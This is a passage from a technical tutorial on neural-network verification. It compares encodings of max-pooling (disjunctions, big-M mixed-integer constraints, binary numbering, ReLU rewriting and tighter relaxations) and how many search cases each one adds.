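Most of these constraints can move outside the "or":

y ≥ x₁, …, y ≥ x_k, and (y ≤ x₁ or … or y ≤ x_k).

The inequalities y ≥ xᵢ hold in every phase, so a verifier can add them once. Phase i then needs only y ≤ xᵢ, which makes y equal to xᵢ and makes xᵢ the largest input.

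The phases overlap when several inputs share the largest value. Ehlers lets the unit be in any of the tied phases, as with a ReLU at 0. Separating the phases with strict inequalities would wrongly exclude ties. For example, if a window's four inputs all come from inactive ReLUs, they are all 0 and none is strictly larger than the others. The query would then exclude every network input that produces such a window, including any counterexamples.

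PyTorch pads the input of a max-pooling layer with negative infinity instead of the zeros used in a convolution, so a padding cell can never be the maximum and the translator can leave it out. With zeros, a corner window whose only input value is −3 would output 0.

### Boolean variables in Planet

Planet, Ehlers's verifier, gives each max-pooling unit one Boolean variable per incoming edge, where pᵢ is true if input i supplies the maximum. Logical clauses make exactly one of the variables true. With four inputs, the clauses are:

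- p₁ or p₂ or p₃ or p₄
- not both pᵢ and pⱼ, for each of the six pairs of inputs

The number of pairs grows quickly with window size. One of Ehlers's test networks, a digit classifier, has 16 inputs and therefore 120 pairs per window.

When the search sets pᵢ to true, Planet adds the equation y = xᵢ to its linear program. The program already contains y ≥ xⱼ for every input xⱼ, so Planet doesn't need to add constraints to make xᵢ the largest.

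Planet can often deduce a phase from bounds alone. In Ehlers's example, a max-pooling unit takes the outputs of two ReLUs, r₁ in [0, 1.5] and r₂ in [0.1, 2]. If the search makes the first ReLU inactive, then r₁ = 0, which is below r₂'s lower bound of 0.1, so r₂ must be the maximum. Planet can also deduce the phases of the inputs from a bound on the maximum. If the maximum has to be at least 0.5 and one of two ReLUs is inactive, the other must be active. Each round of deductions takes time proportional to the size of the network, which is much less than solving a linear program takes.

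Planet also uses the linear program to find candidate phases. It minimizes a weighted sum of the outputs of all units whose phase is still open, with a weight of 1 for each ReLU and 1/10 for each max-pooling unit. Since y can't fall below any input, minimizing it tends to lower it until it equals one of them. Planet stores the phases that such a solution satisfies, and doesn't solve another linear program if the search later chooses them.

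### Bounds in Marabou

Marabou 2.0's rewriting of a two-input maximum, which lets a case split change only bounds, extends directly to k inputs. For each input, Marabou adds a variable

aᵢ = y − xᵢ, with aᵢ ≥ 0,

and the disjunction becomes a₁ ≤ 0 or … or a_k ≤ 0.

Each aᵢ is the maximum y minus input xᵢ. For the window (−3, 4, 2, −2), a₁ to a₄ are 7, 0, 2 and 6. To choose input 2, Marabou lowers the upper bound of a₂ to 0. Since a₂ ≥ 0, this forces a₂ = 0, so y = x₂.

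Marabou undoes the choice by restoring the old bound. Wu and colleagues report that this greatly reduces memory use, because the search no longer has to save the linear solver's whole working table at every split. But the query gets one extra variable and one extra equation per window input. Adding 2×2 pooling after the earlier 16-filter convolution would create 4,096 windows and 16,384 extra variables.

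### One 0/1 variable per input

A mixed-integer solver needs the disjunction in the form of linear inequalities. Tjeng and colleagues use one 0/1 variable aᵢ per input, which is unrelated to Marabou's aᵢ. If input i has bounds lᵢ and uᵢ, their constraints are:

- y ≥ xᵢ for every i
- y ≤ xᵢ + Mᵢ(1 − aᵢ) for every i
- a₁ + … + a_k = 1

The constant Mᵢ is the largest upper bound among the *other* inputs, minus lᵢ. The table gives the constants for a window with four sets of bounds.

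| Input | Bounds | Largest upper bound among the others | Mᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [0, 3] | 4 | 4 |
| x₂ | [1, 2] | 4 | 3 |
| x₃ | [−1, 0.5] | 4 | 5 |
| x₄ | [2, 4] | 3 | 1 |

To prove the encoding correct, we need to show that its solutions are exactly the input-output pairs of the max function.

In any solution of the constraints, exactly one of the 0/1 variables equals 1, say aᵢ. The upper inequality for input i becomes y ≤ xᵢ, and y ≥ xᵢ also holds, so y = xᵢ. Since y is at least as large as every other input, xᵢ is the maximum.

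Take any inputs within their bounds and let y be their maximum. Let i be any input that attains it, and set aᵢ = 1 and the other 0/1 variables to 0. The only constraints left to check are the upper inequalities y ≤ xⱼ + Mⱼ for the other inputs j. The right-hand side is at least lⱼ + Mⱼ, which is the largest upper bound among the inputs other than j. Input i is one of these, so y = xᵢ can't exceed that bound. The constraints therefore allow every pairing of inputs within their bounds with their maximum.

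Several variants differ only in how they switch off the upper inequalities:

- Bunel and colleagues calculate every constant from the largest upper bound in the whole window. In the table, only M₄ would change, from 1 to 2.
- Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, give the solver the rule "if aᵢ = 1, then y ≤ xᵢ" directly. The user then has no constant to choose, but the solver may still convert the rule to a big-M inequality internally. They warn that rules of this kind tend to produce very hard problems.
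- OMLT, a Python library that turns trained networks into optimization problems, uses a separate constant for each pair of inputs.

In the example, Tjeng and colleagues' inequality for x₁ is y ≤ x₁ + 4(1 − a₁). Because the 0/1 variables sum to 1, this is the same as

y ≤ x₁ + 4a₂ + 4a₃ + 4a₄.

OMLT writes

y ≤ x₁ + 2a₂ + 0.5a₃ + 4a₄.

If x₂ is the maximum, for instance, y is at most 2, so the inequality doesn't need to allow for an output of 4. The two inequalities allow the same outputs when the variables are whole numbers. When the variables are fractions, OMLT's version is at least as tight. With all four variables at ¼, it becomes y ≤ x₁ + 1.625 instead of y ≤ x₁ + 3.

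Recent work, such as *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (2025), still uses one variable per input.

### Numbering the inputs in binary

Kouvaros and Lomuscio use fewer 0/1 variables by giving each input a binary number. A window with k inputs needs only ⌈log₂ k⌉ variables, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 2×2 window needs 2 variables instead of 4, and a 3×3 window needs 4 instead of 9.

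For k = 4, call the variables d₁ and d₂ and let M be a sufficiently large constant. The constraints are y ≥ xᵢ for every i, together with:

- y ≤ x₁ + M(d₁ + d₂)
- y ≤ x₂ + M(1 − d₁ + d₂)
- y ≤ x₃ + M(d₁ + 1 − d₂)
- y ≤ x₄ + M(1 − d₁ + 1 − d₂)

Each expression in brackets counts the binary digits in which (d₁, d₂) differs from that input's number. The count is 0 for the selected input and at least 1 for the others, as the table shows.

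| d₁, d₂ | Added to x₁ | Added to x₂ | Added to x₃ | Added to x₄ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | M | M | 2M | y = x₁ |
| 1, 0 | M | 0 | 2M | M | y = x₂ |
| 0, 1 | M | 2M | 0 | M | y = x₃ |
| 1, 1 | 2M | M | M | 0 | y = x₄ |

M must be large enough that adding it once makes an inequality hold for all inputs within their bounds. In the earlier example, M = 5 is enough because every input lies between −1 and 4.

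If k is not a power of 2, some binary numbers don't correspond to any input, and the encoding must forbid them. With three inputs, (1, 1) is unused, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio's rule gives (1 − d₁) + (1 − d₂) ≥ 1, or d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1. Without this constraint, a solver could set both variables to 1, which would switch off all three upper inequalities and let y be larger than every input. The verifier could then report false counterexamples.

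### Fewer variables do not mean fewer cases

The binary numbering leaves the solver with the same four possible outcomes, because two free 0/1 variables have as many combinations as four 0/1 variables that sum to 1.

It also makes the relaxation looser. Suppose all four inputs have bounds [0, 4], so every big-M constant is 4. When all four inputs are 0, the true output is 0.

- **One variable per input:** the solver can set every variable to ¼. Each upper inequality becomes y ≤ 0 + 4·¾, so the relaxation allows outputs up to 3.
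- **Binary numbering:** the solver can set both variables to ½. Every bracket then equals 1, so each upper inequality becomes y ≤ 0 + 4, and the relaxation allows outputs up to 4.

In the second case, the upper inequalities have no effect because the input bounds already imply that y is at most 4.

The encodings also lead to different searches. Fixing d₁ = 0 leaves x₁ and x₃ as candidates, and fixing d₁ = 1 leaves x₂ and x₄. In both cases, the relaxation allows outputs up to 2 when all inputs are 0. With one variable per input, fixing a₁ = 1 selects x₁ and gives y = 0 for the same inputs, while fixing a₁ = 0 leaves three candidates and allows outputs up to about 2.67.

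If the solver has to separate all four outcomes, it makes three splits with either encoding, because every binary tree with four leaves has three branching points. The binary numbering needs at most two successive decisions to select an input from the window, while the other encoding can need three. Any practical advantage of the binary numbering would have to come from this more even tree or from having fewer variables. Kouvaros and Lomuscio do not compare the running times of the two encodings, so their experiments don't show whether either effect outweighs the looser relaxation.

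### Removing inputs that cannot win

Bounds can reduce the number of phases before the search begins. In the earlier window, x₁ is in [0, 3], x₂ is in [1, 2], x₃ is in [−1, 0.5] and x₄ is in [2, 4].

Since x₄ is at least 2, the maximum is too. The input x₃ is at most 0.5, so it can't be the maximum. The input x₂ is at most 2, so it can be the maximum only when it ties with x₄, and the phase for x₄ already covers that tie. The verifier can therefore replace the four-way maximum with y = max(x₁, x₄).

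The bounds allow either of these inputs to be the largest. For example, x₁ is larger if x₁ = 3 and x₄ = 2, and x₄ is larger if x₁ = 3 and x₄ = 4. The simplified constraint has two phases instead of four. It also needs fewer 0/1 variables, whether the solver uses one per input or numbers the inputs in binary.

The rule, as Tjeng and colleagues state it, is to find the largest lower bound in the window and eliminate every input whose upper bound is no greater. Taken literally, this can eliminate every input. If a window follows four stably inactive ReLUs, all of its inputs have bounds [0, 0]. The largest lower bound is 0 and no upper bound exceeds it, so the rule eliminates all four inputs. A query with no phase left has no solution, so the verifier would report any property as proved.

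The pseudocode in the same paper avoids this error by eliminating an input only if its upper bound is strictly below the largest lower bound. But this version keeps x₂ in the example and all four phases in the window of zeros. A translator can safely use the stronger rule if it always keeps one input with the largest lower bound. The window of zeros then reduces to a single phase.

If only one input remains, the max-pooling unit is stable and becomes a linear equation. Ostrovsky and colleagues make this replacement when one input's lower bound is above the upper bound of every other input. In the example, proving that x₁ never exceeds 1.9 would be enough, because y would then always equal x₄.

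Rounding errors matter when two bounds are very close. Planet calculates in double precision, so it treats one value as smaller than another only if the gap is at least 0.0001.

Eliminating inputs can also save time while the verifier is computing bounds. In the example, the interval for x₃ already rules it out, so Tjeng and colleagues would not solve a linear program for it.

The same rule applies to the last layer of a classifier, where the largest output determines the predicted label. Tjeng and colleagues measured how many labels the rule removes for three handwritten-digit classifiers with the same architecture, each trained to withstand a different perturbation size and verified at that size.

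| Maximum change per pixel | Labels eliminated, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.84 |
| 0.3 | 4.57 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 |

Larger perturbations generally give wider bounds, which overlap more and rule out fewer labels. But the training also differed, so the perturbation size may not explain the whole decline.

### Swapping ReLU and max-pooling

Many convolutional networks apply a ReLU to every convolution output and then use max-pooling. The order of the two operations doesn't matter:

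max(ReLU(x₁), …, ReLU(x_k)) = max(0, x₁, …, x_k) = ReLU(max(x₁, …, x_k)).

For the window (−3, 4, 2, −2), applying the ReLUs first gives (0, 4, 2, 0), whose maximum is 4. Pooling first gives 4, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If all the inputs are negative, both orders give 0.

This swap is exact on a computer as well as over the real numbers, because each operation returns either one of its inputs or 0 and therefore involves no rounding.

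The combined function max(0, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) has five outcomes: the output is 0 or one of the four inputs. A verifier that treats the four ReLUs and the maximum separately has many more combinations to consider. The ReLUs have 2⁴ = 16 patterns of phases, and each pattern can combine with four choices of the maximum, which makes 64 nominal combinations. They fall into three groups:

- In 32 combinations, the chosen input is active. Each of these describes a different region of the input space.
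- In 4 combinations, all the ReLUs are inactive. These describe the same region, where every input is at most 0 and the output is 0.
- In 28 combinations, the chosen input is inactive but at least one other is active. This is possible only if every active input is exactly 0, so these combinations add no points to the region where the output is 0.

That leaves 32 + 1 = 33 regions. The swap reduces them to five because the signs of the smaller inputs no longer matter. For example, if x₁ is positive and the largest, the other three inputs can have eight sign patterns, but the output is x₁ in all of them. For k inputs, the number of regions falls from k·2^(k−1) + 1 to k + 1, which for a 3×3 window is a drop from 2,305 to 10.

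Bounds can reduce both numbers. In the earlier convolution example, with pixel changes of up to 0.4, the four window inputs have these bounds:

- x₁ in [−5.4, −0.6]
- x₂ in [1.6, 6.4]
- x₃ in [−0.4, 4.4]
- x₄ in [−4.4, 0.4]

If the verifier splits the two unstable ReLUs, on x₃ and x₄, and then chooses the maximum, the bounds allow six regions. After the swap, the lower bound of 1.6 on x₂ eliminates x₁, x₄ and the constant 0. This leaves y = max(x₂, x₃), which has two phases and no ReLU.

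A verifier could narrow this gap without the swap by detecting that ReLU(x₄) never affects the maximum and skipping that split, which would leave three regions. But it would still split the case where x₂ is the largest input into two, one with x₃ positive and one with x₃ negative.

The verifier can encode the swapped layers as a five-way choice by treating 0 as a fifth input with bounds [0, 0]. The elimination rule then includes the usual test for stable ReLUs: a lower bound of at least 0 on any input removes the constant, and an upper bound of at most 0 removes that input. Alternatively, the verifier can keep a four-way maximum followed by one ReLU. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 combinations of phases, but if the ReLU is inactive, the output is 0 and the verifier does not need to determine which input was the largest.

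Max-pooling and an activation can be applied in either order if the activation never decreases, as with leaky ReLU with a non-negative slope, clipping and the sign function. The order matters for absolute value. For inputs −3 and 1, taking absolute values first gives a maximum of 3, but pooling first gives 1. The order also matters for average pooling with ReLU. On (−3, 4, 2, −2), applying ReLU first gives an average of 1.5, while averaging first gives 0.25.

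If another layer also uses the individual ReLU outputs, for example through a residual connection, the verifier must keep those ReLUs, so the swap saves much less.

### Which tools make the swap

OMLT automatically moves a convolution's activation to after the max-pooling if the pooling layer is the only layer that uses the convolution's output and the activation is not on OMLT's list of unsuitable functions. According to a comment in the source code, this gives a "tighter max pooling formulation".

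The benefit depends on the bounds. Suppose four inputs have bounds of ±4 and are all 0. The true output is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows outputs up to 4 whether the ReLUs come before or after the pooling. The swap reduces the number of cases here, but it doesn't tighten the relaxation at this point.

The swap is also used outside verification. Brainchip's *Source code for quantizeml.models.transforms.relu_maxpool* (2023), part of a tool that prepares networks for low-precision hardware, finds each ReLU followed by max-pooling, reverses the pair, and describes the result as a "strictly equivalent model".

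Verification tools don't seem to use the swap widely. DNNV rewrites networks into forms that more verifiers accept. It can move an activation backward past operations that only reshape the data, but the simplifications listed in *DNN Simplification* don't include moving one past max-pooling. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) names several of the simplifications that the PyRAT verifier makes before analyzing a network, including one that rewrites max-pooling with ReLUs, but it doesn't mention the swap. Wu and colleagues don't mention it either when they describe Marabou's preprocessing.

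These descriptions may omit details of the code, so they don't prove that the tools never make the swap. A user can still reverse the two layers in the model file before running any verifier, since this changes neither the network's weights nor the function it computes.

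## Should max-pooling be kept as it is or rewritten with ReLUs?

A verifier that supports only ReLUs can still handle max-pooling, because

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

The maximum of two inputs a and b can be written as b + ReLU(a − b). If a is larger, the ReLU outputs a − b, and adding b gives a. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0, and the result is b. For a = 4 and b = −3, the formula gives −3 + 7 = 4.

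Reluplex had no built-in max-pooling, so Bunel and colleagues rewrote max-pooling with ReLUs to include Reluplex in their comparison of verifiers. They needed this rewriting even for networks without pooling layers, because they also use a maximum to reduce a property to a single output. For example, "A > 0 or B > 0" becomes max(A, B) > 0. Ehlers instead built max-pooling into Planet to avoid simulating it with many more ReLUs.

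Rewriting max-pooling with ReLUs is exact over the real numbers, so it can change a complete verifier's running time but not its answer. On a computer, it can introduce rounding errors, unlike swapping the order of ReLU and max-pooling. For example, in 32-bit arithmetic, computing max(a, b) as ReLU(a − b) + b with a = 1 and b = −100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1, because a − b rounds to 100,000,000. Errors this large require inputs of very different sizes, which are unlikely within one pooling window.

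### A ReLU that only carries a value

In the formula above, b reaches the sum without passing through a ReLU, as in a residual connection. For verifiers that accept only a chain of affine and ReLU layers, Bunel and colleagues write

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l,

where l is a lower bound on b. The last two terms are the same shift that carries a value past a ReLU layer in a converted residual network. Together they equal b, so they add a unit to the query but no case.

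### Four inputs as a tree or a chain

A 2×2 window needs three pairwise maxima. A tree compares two pairs and then the two winners:

- p = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- q = x₄ + ReLU(x₃ − x₄)
- y = q + ReLU(p − q)

A chain keeps a running maximum and compares it with one new input at a time:

- p = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- q = x₃ + ReLU(p − x₃)
- y = x₄ + ReLU(q − x₄)

Both use three ReLUs that may need a split, which gives 2³ = 8 patterns of phases for only four possible winners. The patterns divide differently:

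| Largest input | Patterns in the tree | Patterns in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 |
| x₃ | 2 | 2 |
| x₄ | 2 | 4 |

In the tree, if x₁ is the largest, the order of x₃ and x₄ doesn't matter, but the ReLU that compares them still has two phases. In the chain, x₄ is the maximum whenever the last ReLU is inactive, whatever the phases of the other two.

A verifier can avoid the surplus patterns by splitting the last ReLU first. In the chain, its inactive phase gives y = x₄, and the constraints already ensure that x₄ is at least as large as the other inputs. Only the active phase needs further splitting, so the search ends with four cases. If the verifier starts with the ReLUs nearest the input, it can end up with all eight.

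The tree has two ReLU layers and the chain has three. For verifiers that need the layered form, each value must be carried through every layer until it has been compared, which takes three ReLUs per window in the tree and six in the chain. For the 4,096 windows after the earlier 16-filter convolution, the total is 24,576 ReLUs for the tree and 36,864 for the chain. In either case, 12,288 of them can need a split.

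One ReLU layer can't compute even the maximum of three numbers, because the creases in a one-layer function run along whole lines or planes, while those of a three-way maximum stop where the three pieces meet. The tree's two layers are therefore the minimum for a 2×2 window. For larger windows, a tree isn't always the shallowest option. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues proved in 2025 that two layers are enough for the maximum of five numbers, where a tree needs three. This probably won't help verifiers much, because the shallower construction uses more ReLUs, and the number of unstable ReLUs usually affects the search more than the number of layers.

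### Four relaxations at one point

The tightness of the relaxation matters as well as the number of patterns, because a verifier needs a tight relaxation to discard cases early. If two inputs, x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0, 2], both equal 1, their maximum is 1, but every convex relaxation over these ranges must also allow larger values.

The maximum is a convex function, so the upper surface of its convex hull depends only on its values at the corners of the input box. The point (1, 1) lies halfway between the corners (1, 0) and (1, 2), where the maximum is 1 and 2 respectively, so the hull allows y up to 3/2 at (1, 1). The inequalities y ≤ x₁ + x₂ and y ≤ 1 + x₂/2 define the whole upper surface.

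Tjeng and colleagues' encoding uses one 0/1 variable per input, with constants M₁ = 2 and M₂ = 1 here. At (1, 1), its upper inequalities are y ≤ 1 + 2(1 − a₁) and y ≤ 1 + (1 − a₂). Because a₁ + a₂ = 1, the second becomes y ≤ 1 + a₁. The two limits are equal at a₁ = 2/3, so y can reach 5/3. Bunel and colleagues' version uses the largest upper bound in the whole window, so M₂ = 2 and y can reach 2.

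In the ReLU rewriting, the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−2, 1] and equals 0 at this point. The upper edge of the ReLU's triangle has height (0 + 2)/3 = 2/3 there, so y can be at most 1 + 2/3 = 5/3.

**Ehlers's constraints.** Planet uses only the lower bounds lᵢ of the inputs. It requires y ≥ xᵢ for every input, and

y ≤ (x₁ − l₁) + … + (x_k − l_k) + the largest lᵢ.

Here this is y ≤ x₁ + x₂, which allows y up to 2.

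The two values of 5/3 agree because writing the ReLU in big-M form and adding x₂ to both sides gives exactly the inequalities of Tjeng and colleagues. With two inputs, the ReLU rewriting and the encoding with one variable per input are therefore the same, up to renaming the 0/1 variable.

Ehlers describes the constraints in Planet as the tightest possible linear ones. This is true if the verifier has only lower bounds. An input with no upper limit can grow until it determines the maximum, so any valid upper inequality must give each input a coefficient of at least 1. When every input is at its lower bound, the inequality must also allow the largest of those bounds. Ehlers's inequality meets both requirements exactly. Interval arithmetic also provides upper bounds, and the example shows that a second inequality, y ≤ 1 + x₂/2, can then tighten the relaxation further.

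### A formulation that reaches the convex hull

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* constructs MILP encodings whose relaxation is the convex hull. It covers the maximum of several affine functions that share the same inputs. Ordinary max-pooling is the special case in which each function returns one input of the window, and the general formula then simplifies. For every subset S of the window, the encoding requires

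y ≤ Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − aᵢ)) over the inputs in S + Σ uᵢaᵢ over the inputs outside S.

As before, aᵢ = 1 selects input i, and y ≥ xᵢ holds for every input. In the two-input example there are four subsets and so four inequalities:

- y ≤ x₁ + x₂
- y ≤ x₁ + 2a₂
- y ≤ x₂ + a₁
- y ≤ a₁ + 2a₂

The first constraint is Ehlers's, and the next two are from Tjeng and colleagues. The last limits the output to a weighted average of the upper bounds. At (1, 1) it becomes y ≤ 2 − a₁, which together with y ≤ 1 + a₁ gives y ≤ 3/2, the same bound as the convex hull. Adding this one inequality to the usual encoding therefore closes the gap in this example.

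A 2×2 window has 16 such inequalities and a 3×3 window has 512. The relaxation also stays as tight as possible when the solver fixes some of the 0/1 variables during the search.

The general version applies when max-pooling directly follows a convolution, as it does after swapping the ReLU and the pooling. The verifier can then treat each convolution output as an affine function of the pixels and use how the window's inputs vary together, which separate bounds on them don't capture. Suppose that a window contains p + q and p − q, with p in [0, 10] and q in [−1, 1]. Both functions range over [−1, 11], so an encoding that uses only these ranges needs big-M constants of 12. At p = 5 and q = 0, where the maximum is 5, its relaxation allows y up to 11. But the two functions never differ by more than 2, so constants of 2 are enough, and the relaxation then allows y only up to 6.

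The ReLU rewriting can have the same advantage. Its ReLU receives the difference (p + q) − (p − q) = 2q. A verifier that combines the two affine steps before computing bounds gets the range [−2, 2] for this difference and also allows at most 6. For functions that share many pixels, a rewritten maximum can therefore have a tighter relaxation than a built-in one that uses only each input's range.

The full formulation for affine functions can have up to 4⁹ = 262,144 inequalities with four functions of nine pixels, as in the example of a 3×3 convolution followed by 2×2 pooling. The solver therefore adds inequalities only as needed, as in Anh-Nguyen and Huchette's method. It can find the most violated one quickly because the best choice for each pixel doesn't depend on the choices for the others.

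The experiments used only ReLU networks without max-pooling. Each network had a convolution with 676 ReLUs, a convolution with no activation function, a fully connected layer of 16 ReLUs and a linear output layer. On 100 robustness queries for a normally trained digit classifier, the geometric mean time fell from 1,233 seconds with the big-M encoding to 174 seconds with the added inequalities. For a second classifier, trained with a penalty on large weights, it fell from 435 seconds to 9. Each run had a 30-minute limit. Max-pooling may also benefit, but its formulas are larger and the experiments didn't test them.

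### Tighter bounds without 0/1 variables

Bound computations and linear programs can use tighter inequalities on x and y alone. For the verifier CNN-Abs, Ostrovsky and colleagues derived a family of them. If λ is a number between the largest lower bound in the window and the smallest upper bound that is at least as large, then

y ≤ λ + Σ cᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ), with cᵢ = max(uᵢ − λ, 0)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

The limit is valid because it is never below the largest input. As that input rises from lᵢ to uᵢ, λ plus the term for that input rises in a straight line from λ to uᵢ. Since λ is at least lᵢ, this line is never below the input. The remaining terms are never negative, so they can only raise the limit.

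CNN-Abs uses this inequality for the smallest and largest allowed λ. It adds a third one that depends on a single input, the one with the largest upper bound u. If l is that input's lower bound, x its value, and v the second-largest upper bound in the window, then

y ≤ v + (u − v)(x − l)/(u − l).

In the two-input example, these formulas reproduce the convex hull. They also give a tighter bound on the window from the earlier elimination example, where x₁ is in [0, 3], x₂ is in [1, 2], x₃ is in [−1, 0.5] and x₄ is in [2, 4]. At (2, 1.5, 0, 3) the true maximum is 3. Ehlers's inequality allows values up to 6.5, which is worse than the plain upper bound of 4, while CNN-Abs allows values up to 3.5. In a small example network from Ostrovsky and colleagues, a linear program gives an output bound of 6.5 with the new inequalities and 7 with the best earlier ones, the same as interval arithmetic.

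Even with these bounds, CNN-Abs always reaches a correct answer eventually if it calls a complete verifier and can restore the original network when necessary.

Back-substitution methods such as DeepPoly normally keep only one upper and one lower inequality for each unit. MaxLin, presented by Xiao, Ma and colleagues in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, takes its upper bound from the single-input inequality above, which is algebraically identical to the third inequality in CNN-Abs. Its lower bound is y ≥ xᵢ, where xᵢ is the input whose interval has the largest midpoint.

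Xiao and colleagues made this choice because pooling usually follows a ReLU. They prove that their upper bound minimizes the volume between the bounds for the ReLU and the pooling together, provided the ReLU's upper bound is the edge of its triangle. Earlier methods minimized the volume for the pooling layer alone.

No single upper inequality is best everywhere. The table shows the largest output each method allows at (1, 1) and for a four-input window in which every input equals 0 and has bounds [0, 4]. The ReLU rewritings use interval bounds for the intermediate maxima.

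| Relaxation | Two inputs at (1, 1) | Four inputs at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 1 | 0 |
| Convex hull | 3/2 | 0 |
| CNN-Abs | 3/2 | 0 |
| MaxLin | 3/2 | 4 |
| One 0/1 variable per input | 5/3 | 3 |
| ReLU chain | 5/3 | 3.5 |
| ReLU tree | 5/3 | 4 |
| Ehlers | 2 | 0 |

When all four inputs are at their lower bounds, Ehlers's constraints are exact, but the ReLU tree allows an output of 4. That is already the largest possible output, so the tree gives no useful bound. It loses accuracy at each level, because the first comparisons allow p and q to reach 2 and the last adds another 2. The chain loses slightly less because x₃ and x₄ enter its later comparisons with their exact values. MaxLin's bound also allows 4, because it becomes a constant when the two largest upper bounds are equal.

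### What the experiments measured

The clearest evidence that max-pooling bounds matter comes from MaxLin. Xiao and colleagues added it to existing verifiers, changing only how they handled max-pooling. For each network, they averaged the certified radius, meaning the largest image perturbation a method could prove harmless, over ten images.

On a five-layer digit classifier with 52,872 neurons, MaxLin gave a radius of 0.0271 for changes to every pixel, compared with 0.0129 for CNN-Cert, an earlier incomplete verifier. This 111% improvement was the largest in the study. The largest improvements over the other methods were 62% over DeepPoly, 49% over Ti-Lin and 40% over 3DCertify. MaxLin did worse in only one comparison, by 1.4% against 3DCertify, and ran up to 5.1 times faster than that tool. On a network with 703,512 neurons for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, its radius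 for the same kind of change was only 4% larger than Ti-Lin's.

In the two-input example, CNN-Cert and the ReLU rewriting give the same upper bound, y ≤ 2/3 + x₁/3 + 2x₂/3. The comparison therefore suggests that a rewritten network could also lose a good deal of precision. This evidence is weak, because the two methods' upper bounds differ for larger windows, and their lower bounds differ too.

Although MaxLin is incomplete, Xiao and colleagues report that it verified more images in less time than several branch-and-bound tools, including α,β-CROWN. A complete verifier can verify fewer images than an incomplete one only if it runs out of time or memory.

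A second incomplete method, *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), does use the rewriting. It turns each window into a chain of ReLUs that starts from 0, which is safe because the inputs have already passed through a ReLU. It then applies a convex relaxation that Wong and Kolter developed for ReLU networks. To save time, it subtracts the interval for the running maximum from the interval for the next input instead of computing bounds for each comparison separately.

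The table shows some of their results on handwritten digits. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of 100 images proved robust, and the others give the average time per image in seconds.

| Network and training | Maximum change | CAPM | DeepPoly | PRIMA | CAPM time | DeepPoly time | PRIMA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, normal | 0.03 | 65 | 40 | 79 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 230 |
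| Small, adversarial | 0.04 | 84 | 53 | 85 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 150 |
| Medium, normal | 0.01 | 93 | 95 | 96 | 4.7 | 10.7 | 15.4 |
| Large, normal | 0.01 | 73 | 86 | 86 | 338 | 1,493 | 5,560 |

PRIMA, which relaxes groups of neurons together, proved at least as much as CAPM in every test on digits but took far longer. DeepPoly also proved more than CAPM on the large network. CAPM did much better than both on color images. On a small CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 0.0024, it verified 87.5% of the images, compared with 26% for PRIMA and 25% for DeepPoly. These results show that a rewritten network can be practical to verify, but they don't show that the rewriting helped, because the methods differ in more than their treatment of max-pooling.

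Bai and colleagues also compared CAPM with α,β-CROWN, but they counted every image that needed branch and bound as unverified, because that step required more than 13 gigabytes of graphics memory or more than five minutes per image. The comparison therefore excludes the step that makes α,β-CROWN complete. Under this rule, CAPM verified 95 images on one normally trained network and α,β-CROWN verified none.

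### When to rewrite

Rewriting max-pooling with ReLUs lets any ReLU verifier handle it, including complete ones. PyRAT does this automatically. If a tool supports max-pooling directly, whether rewriting is worthwhile depends mostly on how many inputs in each window can still be the maximum.

The translator should remove inputs that can't be the maximum before rewriting anything. In the elimination example, only x₁ and x₄ remain, so the rewriting needs one ReLU instead of three. That ReLU has the same two phases as a built-in maximum and, as shown above, the same relaxation as the encoding with one variable per input, so rewriting loses little when two candidates remain. With three or more candidates, the rewriting introduces surplus patterns and its relaxation can become much looser.

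Swapping the order of the ReLU and the pooling before the rewrite also helps. If four ReLUs come before a four-way maximum, the rewritten window has seven ReLUs that may need a split. After the swap it has four, three for the comparisons and one for the result.

A translator that writes its own constraints can recover some of the lost precision by adding Ehlers's inequality or those of CNN-Abs to the rewritten window. These inequalities are linear, and they can't exclude a counterexample because they hold for every real input. In the window of four zeros, Ehlers's inequality alone would reduce the tree's limit from 4 to 0. A user who rewrites the model file can't add these constraints, because the file describes only how to compute the network.

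Rewriting max-pooling with ReLUs might help where α,β-CROWN has memory problems, despite the looser relaxation, because the tool's branching works best on ReLUs. Bai and colleagues did not run it on the rewritten networks. A direct test would run the same complete verifier on both versions of each query, which none of the experiments above did.

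## How many extra cases does each layer add to the search?

In the worst case, a search has to consider every combination of phases, so the number of cases is the product of all the units' phase counts. Affine outputs and residual additions have one phase each, so they add no cases.

| Unit | Phases |
|---|---|
| Output of a convolution, average pooling, inference-time batch normalization or fully connected layer | 1 |
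| Residual addition | 1 |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value, sign | 2 |
| Clipping, including ReLU6, hard tanh and hard sigmoid | 3 |
| Maximum of k inputs | k |
| Maximum of k inputs and 0 | k + 1 |
| Rounding | one per integer in range |

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives a general upper bound of K^U phase combinations for U unstable units with at most K phases each. Each ReLU that becomes stable halves this number, so stabilizing ten divides it by 1,024.

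### Counting one small network

Suppose a network applies a 2×2 convolution, with stride 1 and no padding, to a 5×5 single-channel image, giving a 4×4 grid of 16 values. Each value passes through a ReLU, and max-pooling then reduces four non-overlapping 2×2 windows to one output each.

The 16 ReLUs have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of phases, and the four pooling windows have 4⁴ = 256 combinations of largest inputs, for a nominal total of 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 cases. If the verifier applies the pooling before the ReLUs, each window becomes a maximum of four inputs and 0, and the total falls to 5⁴ = 625.

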